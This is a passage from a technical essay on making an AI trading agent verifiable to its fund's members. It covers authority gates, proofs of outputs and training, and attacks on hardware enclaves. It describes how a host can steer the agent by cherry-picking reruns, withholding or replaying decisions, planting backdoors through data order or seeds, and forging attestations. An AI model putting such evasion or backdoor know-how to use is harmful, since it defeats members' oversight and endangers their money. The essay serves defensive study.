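If the code is frozen, members only need to review it once. The owner could freeze a dstack contract by transferring it to an address that nobody controls. This would also freeze the list of approved machines. If the list contained only one machine and that machine failed, the agent could not get its keys anywhere else, and the members would lose their money. The owner would therefore have to set the contract to allow any machine before giving it up.

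For an emergency stop, the agent could check a public contract before every payment and refuse to pay while the stop was on. The person who controls the stop could not steal the money or choose trades, but could prevent the fund from selling during a crash. The members' money would also be stuck if the agent never restarted, so the original code would need an exit, such as returning each member's share to a preset address after two weeks.

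The best arrangement for the fund is probably to let any one signer stop the agent immediately but require three signatures to restart it or change its code. In the example above, payments would stop on Monday morning, and the members would miss some trades during the wait instead of losing their savings. One hostile signer could keep stopping the agent, so the others would need to be able to remove that person.

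### From source code to running program

A fingerprint does not show whether a program is safe, so the signers have to read the source code. They also need evidence that the program was built from that code, which a reproducible build provides. Zhou and colleagues use reproducible builds for dstack's operating system but consider them often impractical for complex applications. They build the key-management service inside an enclave instead, and the hardware attests to the result.

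*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a similar system. Builds of the same code often differ because compilers insert timestamps or because parts of the build finish in a different order. Kettle avoids this problem because a signer only has to check a hardware signature and compare some fingerprints. The fund would then depend on the hardware twice, because someone who could forge attestations could fake both the build record and the evidence of what is running. The record also does not show that the build's inputs are safe. If the company used a library with a backdoor, the record would correctly identify the library, but the backdoor would still be there.

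Reproducible builds may be more practical than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, a large free operating system, would block new packages that its systems could not reproduce. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of packages already passed, although Gevers (2026) expected some exceptions. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) also found that Nix, a system that tightly controls the build environment, can produce identical rebuilds at scale.

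Old programs are harder to reproduce. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 past versions of Android apps that had once passed a reproducibility test. Rebuilding became less reliable as build environments changed. If the fund's members failed to reproduce a five-year-old agent, they might not know whether someone had tampered with it or they just lacked the right compiler. They should archive the compiler and libraries along with the source.

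Rebuilding also fails to expose a backdoor in the compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler altered to recognise two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password. When it compiled its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler. The alterations would therefore persist even after Thompson removed them from the source. If all five signers built the agent with a compiler altered in this way to target it, their fingerprints would match and every build would contain the same backdoor.

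Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves, but Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a way to check a suspect compiler using a second, trusted one. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, Wheeler compiles its source with the trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The first result will usually differ from the suspect compiler's binary but should behave as the source specifies. The second should therefore match that binary exactly, if the suspect compiler has not been corrupted and the process is deterministic. Wheeler formally proved that, under stated assumptions, a match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted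 Lisp compiler.

Another answer is to build the compilers up from a very small program. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a collection of more than 22,000 software packages whose chain of compilers begins with a 357-byte program. The process still needs a ready-made 25 MiB program to run the first steps, and the developers have not yet dealt with the Linux kernel. Both answers show only that a program matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. For a small fund, a harmful line that tired reviewers miss is probably a bigger danger than a corrupted compiler.

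### Agents that change without an update

An agent can also change while its code stays the same. After a year of adding notes to its memory, the fund's agent may trade quite differently even though its fingerprint is the same.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions also restores its behaviour. The agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, had instructions to be careful. Tallam replaced them with instructions to be decisive, then let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the careful instructions but left the memories in place. Another model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score for decisive behaviour was 2.0 under the original instructions, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained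 was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This estimate is rough because it comes from only five tasks and one model family. Still, it suggests that the committee should also restore the memory from before a bad update if it reverses that update.

One proposal is to treat what an agent learns more like code. Under *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent can't change a skill it has loaded unless a person approves. The system logs the request, and the changed skill needs a new check before the next session. This might work for skills that rarely change, but a committee that had to approve every note about every trade would soon stop reading the notes. For memory, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes controls for auditing and recovery, but lists verification after deletion as an unsolved problem.

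*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes a system that lets the agent learn freely but fixes its authority. When the agent starts, the system takes a fingerprint of a statement of the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and the most authority it may use. A gate outside the model determines what each proposed action would do, such as read a secret or change a file, and refuses any action that exceeds that authority. Tightening the limits needs no permission, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and changes the fingerprint. In the fund's case, the committee would have to be the operator, because otherwise the company could loosen the limits itself.

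Qin and colleagues prove that, over n checks by the gate,

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

Here δ_A(n) bounds the probability that the gate misjudges at least one action, δ_impl bounds the probability that an action bypasses the gate, and δ_hash bounds the probability that someone substitutes a different statement undetected. The bound holds whatever the agent learns, as long as it cannot alter the gate or the statement.

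The researchers tested several gates against 32 disguised attempts at forbidden actions. A gate that relied on the actions' names allowed 75% of the attempts, while one that tracked which files each action opened allowed none. But the researchers designed these attempts themselves, and a learning agent might find others. They acknowledge that a completely reliable gate is impossible in general for agents that can run arbitrary code.

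In *Governable Individuals* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues warn that people who have to sign too often will start signing automatically. They suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance.

Such a gate could restrict the fund's agent to approved exchanges and a daily spending limit. But like a filter on large payments, it could not distinguish permitted trades that served the members from those that served the company.

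## Proving how an agent was trained and what it runs

The committee can approve every line of the fund's code and still not know what produced a particular trade. The approved code sends market prices to a model on another company's servers and acts on the reply. If the code runs outside an enclave, whoever operates the machine could change the reply before the code acts on it. Even if nobody changes the reply, the committee members never saw how the model was trained.

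### A proof for every output

VET, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, deals with rewritten replies. It begins with an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one's replies. The entry for a model contains its name, the address of the service that runs it, and the public key of whoever vouches for the exchange. It also contains fingerprints of the code that turns the agent's transcript into a web request and the response back into text. The fingerprint of the whole document is the agent's identity, so an operator who swaps the model creates a different agent.

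The execution trace of a run records the model's output at each step and, for each tool call, the tool's name, the input and the reply. The host attaches a proof to every model call and tool call. A member's software checks each proof and then checks that the parts of the trace are consistent with each other. For instance, if the price service returned $41, the model's next prompt must contain $41.

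Grigor and colleagues define a message as authentic if the agent has a valid trace in which the message appears as an output or as the input to a tool. An honest host must always be able to prove that such a message is authentic, and a dishonest host must have only a negligible chance of passing off any other message as authentic. VET meets both requirements as long as the proof for each component meets them.

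The VET paper also defines a stronger property, host-independent autonomy, which VET does not achieve. That property requires that members can authenticate everything they see from the agent, and that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means, such as suppressing outputs or changing their timing.

### What each proof asks members to trust

An enclave can run a model or tool itself, or it can act as a relay, forwarding requests to an outside service and signing a record of the exchange. The relay can read everything it forwards, including access keys, so its users rely on the enclave to keep that data secret as well as to run the right code.

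A succinct cryptographic proof needs no special hardware. The host runs the calculation and produces a short proof that anyone can check quickly without repeating the work.

A notarised web session relies on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. The host and an independent notary operate the connection jointly, so that neither can complete it alone and only the host can read the contents. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The host can then show members most of the transcript while hiding its access key. Grigor and colleagues prefer this method for models available only over the internet because the model provider does not have to change anything.

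| Proof | What members must trust | Time, compared with an ordinary call |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave running the model or tool | The chip manufacturer and the enclave's software | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Enclave relay | The same, plus the outside service | About the same |
| Succinct cryptographic proof | The cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Notarised web session | The notary and the outside service | 2 to 5 times |

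These are Grigor and colleagues' estimates from December 2025, and the one for cryptographic proofs may already be out of date. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists an older system that needs over 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one 2,048-token prompt. It also lists a vendor, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one graphics processor. At that speed, a 500-token trading decision would take about ten seconds. The fund would have to run an open model, since only someone with the weights can produce the proof.

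To measure the delay that notarisation adds, Grigor and colleagues timed short requests to five models. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds, a call through an enclave relay took 2.0, and the first notarised message took 2.5. An agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so later messages take longer unless the agent summarises the old ones. The 32nd notarised message took 6.6 seconds, 3.7 times as long as a direct call, and for a small, fast Mistral model the ratio was 7.9. Grigor and colleagues say the ratio is typically below three. This is about right for a whole session, since 32 notarised messages took 136 seconds, against about 58 for 32 direct calls.

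VeriTrade, a trading agent, sends requests for public data through an enclave relay. It uses notarised sessions for calls to Claude, because those calls carry an access key and may include private prompts. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when a relay also handled the Claude calls. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters to a fund that trades once an hour.

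The notary matters more, because a host that colluded with it could fabricate a conversation. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's job among several organisations or running it inside an enclave, which added about 12% to the time. The fund's coordinator could also act as notary, so that the company could not forge a session without the coordinator's help. The members should also insist on seeing the whole prompt, because the host could put an order to buy in any part it was able to hide.

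A notarised session shows only that the reply came from the provider's server. Every proof would still be valid if the provider secretly ran a cheaper model, the kind of substitution that Cai and colleagues found hard to detect.

### Steering an agent whose outputs are all genuine

Suppose the company still runs the fund's machine and owns a little-known token that it would like the fund to buy. The agent makes a decision every hour. Because the model's answers vary, at 10 a.m. it has a one in ten chance of choosing the token. The company runs the agent 22 times on the same prices and publishes only a run in which it buys. The chance of getting at least one such run is

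1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

The members see one prompt, one reply and one trade, all with valid proofs, and no sign of the discarded runs.

The company can influence each trade without forging anything. At 11 a.m. the agent decides to sell the token, but the company withholds the decision, so the agent appears to have chosen to do nothing. At noon the agent decides to buy a different coin. The company buys some first, then releases the decision five minutes later, after the price has risen. At 1 p.m. the company could resend an authentic purchase order from the previous week, because VET does not guarantee that a proof is recent.

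Grigor and colleagues propose stopping such replays with timestamps or a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. The fund could also require a numbered decision every hour, including decisions to do nothing, so that gaps would show.

Repeated runs are harder to prevent. One option is to run the model in an enclave and derive its random choices from the beacon's number for that hour. If the arithmetic was exactly repeatable, 22 runs on the same prices would all give the same answer. The rules would also have to fix the minute at which the agent reads the prices, or the company could choose the minute that suited it. A proof can't ensure that a decision is sent, so the fund would still need a second host to deliver any that the company withheld.

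### Checking where the weights came from

VET does not verify how the model was trained. If the company trained the model itself, the coordinator will also want to check that the weights came from the data and procedure the company declared.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers keep a log of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier could rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the results. This was meant to prove who had trained a model, on the assumption that faking a log would take as much work as the training itself. Other researchers found a counterexample to that assumption. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody could make such a scheme provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

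*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of proving which data produced the weights, even when the trainer can use any feasible amount of computing power to cheat. The trainer's record must be faithful, meaning that rerunning the declared training produces the declared checkpoints. It must also be unique, meaning that the trainer can't find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. Without the second condition, the trainer could claim that training had started from the finished model.

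For the fund, a check along these lines would work as follows:

1. The company commits to its dataset and training code by publishing their fingerprints.
2. The coordinator then supplies a random number, from which the training program derives the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The company trains the model and commits to a checkpoint at regular intervals.
4. The coordinator picks some segments at random, reruns each from its opening checkpoint and compares the result with the closing one.
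5. The members check that the final checkpoint has the same fingerprint as the weights in the agent's enclave.

If the company knew in advance which segments the coordinator would rerun, it could cheat in the others. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore draws the segments using a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block on a blockchain. The trainer can then delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn, so it never has to store more than one pass through the data plus the drawn segments.

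### Who chooses the random numbers

Choi and colleagues calculate the number that starts the training, called the seed, from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r),

where H is a fingerprinting function, each d is one item of training data and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, which reshuffles the entire dataset. This makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that fits existing checkpoints.

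But the trainer can choose r, which gives it about 4.3 billion seeds to pick from. That choice matters because a trainer can in principle plant a backdoor just by reordering the data (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain simple models, a trainer can follow the prescribed procedure exactly and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers it uses.

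Letting the coordinator choose r after the company has committed to its data moves this freedom from the company to the coordinator. It would be safer if both committed to secret numbers and then revealed them for the program to combine. The result is unpredictable as long as one of them chose honestly. The coordinator should also record every number it issues, because the company could otherwise keep abandoning training runs until it got a seed it liked.

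### How much a rerun can catch

Running the same training twice usually produces slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Choi and colleagues therefore count a rerun as a match if its weights are close to the claimed checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment of training. A trainer could hide a small enough change within that tolerance.

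Choi and colleagues also use a test that needs no retraining. A language model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. A verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the trainer declared for that segment. In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published models with up to a billion, the test exposed invented checkpoints and missing data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The test can't reveal data added in secret, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. They also say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

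Random checks are weakest against a company that cheats only briefly. If the company falsified one training segment out of a thousand and the coordinator reran fifty at random, the cheating would have a 95% chance of going undetected. A backdoor may need only a few data points, so falsifying one segment could be enough to insert it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks far more often. It records every update to the weights in a chain of fingerprints and replays a random 1% of the updates during training. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. It detected harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time, but the experiments spread the tampering evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, a trainer who falsifies 460 updates has about a 1% chance of escaping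 detection, while one who falsifies a single update has a 99% chance. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate, so the fund's members would have to believe that the company couldn't break it.

### Covering the whole run

If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, a check needs no tolerance for numerical differences and can detect any change. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. To make the training exactly repeatable, they fixed the order of every addition, the treatment of very small numbers, the random numbers and the order of the data. They published a fingerprint for each of the run's roughly 81,000 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same weights.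 Replaying every step would be too expensive for a single auditor, so Gensyn proposes that many volunteers each certify a few.

Gensyn describes its library of repeatable operations as proprietary, so an auditor who relies on it is trusting the trainer's software. Gensyn's training run took 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors and was about five times slower than a well-optimised equivalent. Much of the slowdown comes from requiring identical results on different kinds of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that exact repeatability on the same hardware added only 1.6% to 8.2% overhead when training a 7-billion-parameter model. A coordinator that could rent the company's type of machine might therefore get exact replays with fairly little slowdown.

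The coordinator could also pay someone else to repeat the whole run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor retrains the model and, if the results differ, uses a binary search to find the step where the two runs parted. *Verde* (2025) has a referee settle such disputes. The trainers compare 100 checkpoints, rerun the first segment that differs with finer checkpoints, and continue until they reach a single step. The extra work is

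1/100 + 1/100² + 1/100³ + … ≈ 1%

of the training, though the checkpoints take up a few terabytes. This would catch even one false step, provided that at least one trainer was honest. It also at least doubles the cost of training.

Jia and colleagues save money by repeating only random parts of the training run on several cloud services and looking for updates that don't resemble the others. When half the services were each inserting a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It relies on the services not colluding, and it would miss a service that cheated only in a part that wasn't repeated.

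### Proofs that keep the model secret

All these checks require the company to show someone its data and weights. Training inside an enclave might avoid this, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that the guarantee would depend on the hardware's isolation and its resistance to side channels. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems but require much more computation.

Proofs of training are becoming practical for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model. One common method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that proving one training step with this method takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take up to three days on one processor. The fund could probably afford that, but the proof would cover only the company's changes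 and not the original model.

Proving a whole training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could work for the largest models. The trainer would commit to intermediate results during training, an independent device would record traffic between the machines, and the trainer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% overhead for the trainer and that a working prototype would take about 36 months from June 2026. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

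In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer proves how well the finished model scores on test texts, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't tailor the model to the test. A model with a backdoor would still pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

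### What a perfect record would leave open

If the company published its training data, used a jointly chosen seed and let auditors replay every step exactly, the members would know which documents the model had learned from, but not whether those documents were harmless. If the published data included a few hundred invented news articles linking a certain phrase to the company's token, the audit would confirm only that the model had trained on them.

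Nobody could find those articles by reading everything, since a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 1,900 years to read a dataset the size of OPEN-1B's. Software can search for a known phrase, but the members wouldn't know which phrase to look for. Donaghy and colleagues' record lets an auditor be certain which data was present, but finding out what the model learned from that data still requires testing the model. Their claim that the record lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present therefore seems too strong.

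The record might also begin too late. If the company started from someone else's model, the members would need a record for that model too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use, but most developers don't publish enough for anyone to check such a history. If another model generated some of the training data, that model's preferences could have influenced the data.

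Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training and the trainer can't commit to it in advance. A complete record would have to include the tasks, the model's attempts and the program that scored them. If that program gave slightly higher scores for buying the company's token, an exact replay would reproduce the bias.

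The record would be most useful after something went wrong. If the agent made a suspicious purchase just after a strange phrase appeared in the news, the members could search the committed data for that phrase and see when the model learned from it. The company couldn't substitute a cleaner dataset afterwards, and knowing this might discourage it from planting the articles.

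## Physical attacks on the hardware that keeps developers out

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on an enclave. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave separates whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. The fund's members no longer have to trust the company running the machine, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can open the machine's case. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open the case can defeat the enclave with about $1,000 of equipment.

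### WireTap and TEE.fail

A processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory can spot repeated values and sometimes work out a secret from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) calls deterministic encryption a step back from the enclaves on personal computers. Intel accepted weaker encryption so that an enclave system could protect 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

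Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out both attacks. The times below come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Hardware | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory |
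| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to extract a key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| What the researchers forged | SGX attestations that Intel's verification software accepted | SGX and TDX attestations with Intel's highest trust rating |
| Where they showed it | Four blockchain networks: Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE | Dstack, Secret, and test versions of BuilderNet and Automata |

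TEE.fail matters more for AI agents because it breaks TDX, the technology that TEE_HEE used. The researchers extracted the machine-specific key that certifies attestation keys, so they could sign any statement on any computer. One of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost around $170,000, which made the attack easier to dismiss.

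Chuang and colleagues ran a language-model application on dstack with no enclave protection, and it still passed the checks for both the processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations. The GPU's attestation was a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. On BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks, a dishonest operator could trade ahead of users without detection. Flashbots, which helps run BuilderNet, replied that it had planned for this kind of attack and that these attacks had not compromised any production system.

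Attackers can sometimes steal keys without forging an attestation. Every validator on the Secret network holds the same master key inside an enclave, and the researchers obtained that key by reading one machine's private key directly. On AMD's processors, they also extracted a signing key from a program running inside an enclave. Replacing the attestation system would therefore not be enough to protect a wallet key.

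Keysight (2025) describes a third attack, Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed independently. The devices used in WireTap and Battering RAM cost between $50 and $1,000.

### A valid attestation for a program that isn't running

Suppose the company keeps the fund's machine in its own office. It extracts the processor's key and creates a wallet on an ordinary laptop. It then uses the extracted key to sign a false statement that the approved program is running in an enclave and controls that wallet. The members build the published source code and get the same measurement as the one in the statement, and the signature traces back to Intel, so they move their money to the new address. The company has the wallet's key and can take the money at any time. Until then, it can choose the trades itself or let a different program choose them.

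The committee's veto over updates wouldn't prevent this, because the company can now forge the attestation that dstack's key-management service checks before releasing the agent's keys. The list of approved machines is the remaining barrier. If the contract accepts any machine, as a frozen contract may have to, anyone who extracted a key from their own server could request the fund's wallet key, not just the company.

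The same forgery would work against an enclave relay used to authenticate the agent's conversations with Claude, but not against a notarised web session, unless the notary ran in an enclave that the company could physically access.

The hardware had this weakness before anyone published it, so TEE_HEE's attestation from October 2024 is only as trustworthy as whoever had physical access to that machine.

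### Evidence of who has the machine

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes three things that people often conflate. Confidential execution is the isolation and encryption that stop other software on the machine from reading the agent. Measurement is signed evidence of which program is running. Physical custody concerns who controls the hardware and whether they protect it from tampering. Chip manufacturers supply the first two, but an ordinary attestation contains no evidence about physical custody.

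This gap caused little trouble while companies used enclaves mainly for their own work in the cloud. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that a business renting a machine from Google has a contract and can sue if something goes wrong. The fund's members have no such contract. They see an internet address and an attestation, which would look the same whether the machine was in a guarded data centre or in the company's office. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, made the same complaint in an interview quoted in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025): "I don't even have a way to verify where the server is."

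The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers them out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. In response to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel advised people who rely on a machine to understand how well its owner protects it physically. It also recommended an optional memory-integrity setting on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the underlying encryption on existing processors, so these machines will stay vulnerable.

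The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud provider. At a Google data centre, for example, an attacker would have to get past armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, then attach a device to a running server unnoticed. The position is much less reasonable for an agent whose developer is also its host, because the enclave is meant to keep out the developer, who has physical access to the machine.

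### What a cloud provider could still do

Moving the agent to Google's data centre denies the company physical access to the hardware, but it gives Google custody of the machine. Google also supplies the firmware, the first code that runs when the machine starts. According to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes this firmware in compiled form and signs its fingerprint, but does not publish the source code. Members can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's, but they can't easily find out what it does.

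Google also gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these tables can contain code. A 2025 attack called BadAML used such code to read and alter an enclave's memory. Intel's hardware can measure the tables, but Google publishes no signed reference values to compare them with, so a harmful table could go undetected. Microsoft has published the source code of a similar layer in its Azure cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

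Large customers can get engineering help that a fund with forty members is unlikely to be offered. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, say that Google and Apple jointly engineered an open-source host stack for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes users' AI requests.

A government could also force a provider to cooperate. The essay's example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that forbids the recipient from telling the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The essay suggests that a compelled cloud provider could capture data as it enters or leaves the enclave, and that the government could make the chip manufacturer surrender a processor's signing keys. The essay calls the second suggestion speculative because it assumes that manufacturers keep those keys. A demand for records may not be enough to make a provider change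 its firmware, so a government might need a stronger legal power. But if the provider and the manufacturer both answer to the same government, the members can't rule out forced cooperation by checking attestations.

The company is a more likely threat to the fund than a government, and the company probably can't compel Google to do anything. Google also has far more to lose from tampering with a customer's enclave than it could gain from a small fund. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, argued that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is the wrong goal. Glaze sees the technology as useful because it makes forced disclosure of customer data too expensive.

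### Proving which data centre a machine is in

If the members accept a cloud provider such as Google as custodian, they still need to know that the agent is on one of its machines. Even a forged attestation has to include Intel's certificate for the processor whose key the forger extracted, and that certificate identifies the processor. The company could therefore pass a check against Google's list of processors only by extracting a key from one of those processors.

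Google now offers such a check. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry where anyone can look up a processor's identifier and find its region and when Google last provisioned its certificates. The attestation can also contain a fingerprint of the virtual machine's identity, which includes the number of the customer project renting it. If the coordinator published its project number, the members could confirm that the agent was running in the coordinator's account and not the company's. Flashbots already uses the registry but would prefer a scheme open to every hosting company.

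Intel has proposed a system called platform ownership endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format, in which a hosting company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Members compare the machine's identifier in that statement with the one in the attestation. They also have to decide whose signatures to accept, since the developer could start its own hosting firm and endorse the machine in its office.

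Neither check shows that the host's software can be trusted. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses a second security chip that the cloud provider vouches for. That chip keeps its own record of how the machine started. A verifier checks that this record matches the enclave's and that the enclave's attestation names the second chip's signing key. This exposes a company that runs the agent in its office and borrows evidence from a genuine cloud server. On a server that the customer controls completely, the method also checks the software beneath the enclave.

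| Method | What it adds | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | One Amazon signature covering the program and its host | In use, but without encrypted memory, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft's signature that the machine is in Azure | In use |
| Google's registry | A public record that the processor is Google's | In use for Intel TDX machines |
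| Intel's ownership endorsements | A signed statement from any hosting company | Draft format in July 2026; the first release of Intel's tool only extracts machine identifiers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Evidence about the location and, on some servers, the host's software | Research prototype on Google's machines |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Witnesses who confirm which provider has a machine | Early human-witness stage |

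In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced the first release of Intel's tool. The Proof of Cloud alliance held its first ceremony in late 2025, and according to zkVerify (2025), participants attested five machines there, at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Phala, a member, says anyone can use the system to confirm the physical location of every node in its cloud. But the Ritual employee's essay found that outsiders could not yet search the promised public registry, so Phala's description seems to overstate what members of a fund could check for themselves.

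All these methods depend on accurate records. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a dishonest data-centre operator who removes an endorsed machine from the building. The machine still passes the checks until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. Intel's draft has no built-in way to cancel an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements last five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. A factory reset gives a machine a new identifier that old endorsements don't cover, but a thief is unlikely to reset it. The fund should insist on endorsements that last only weeks.

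### Machines with GPUs

If the fund replaced Claude with an open model in its own enclave, it would probably need a GPU. Enclaves with GPUs are available. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines attestation of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, tested with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced that H100-type GPUs were generally available in Confidential Space, Google's service for running programs that even their operator can't inspect. Customers can also have Intel, rather than Google, verify attestations.

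Custody checks are less advanced for GPUs. Google's registry and Intel's endorsements identify the processor but not the GPU. A GPU's own attestation isn't enough, because TEE.fail showed that a dishonest host could present an attestation borrowed from another computer. The members must first verify that the processor's enclave is genuine, then rely on the program inside it to check the GPU.

The processor check isn't available on every machine. Google's newer machines with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, which were in preview in June 2026, use AMD processors. The registry depends on an identifier in Intel's certificates, so it doesn't cover them, and the Ritual employee wrote in their essay that they knew of no AMD equivalent to Intel's endorsements. The fund might do better with an older GPU paired with an Intel processor whose location it can check.

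### Why more operators help with honesty but not secrecy

The coordinator could avoid depending on one cloud provider by running a copy of the agent with each of five. This protects integrity, meaning that the agent follows its program. If all five copies receive the same prices and one reports a different trade, the members know that something is wrong. But secrecy gets worse, because each provider now has a machine containing the agent's notes and keys.

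Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The chance that all five are dishonest, and could agree on the same false trade, is

0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million.

The chance that at least one is dishonest, and could leak the secrets, is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

With one operator, both risks would be 5%. Secret's network was the worst case of the second problem, because one compromised validator was enough to expose the key that all the validators shared.

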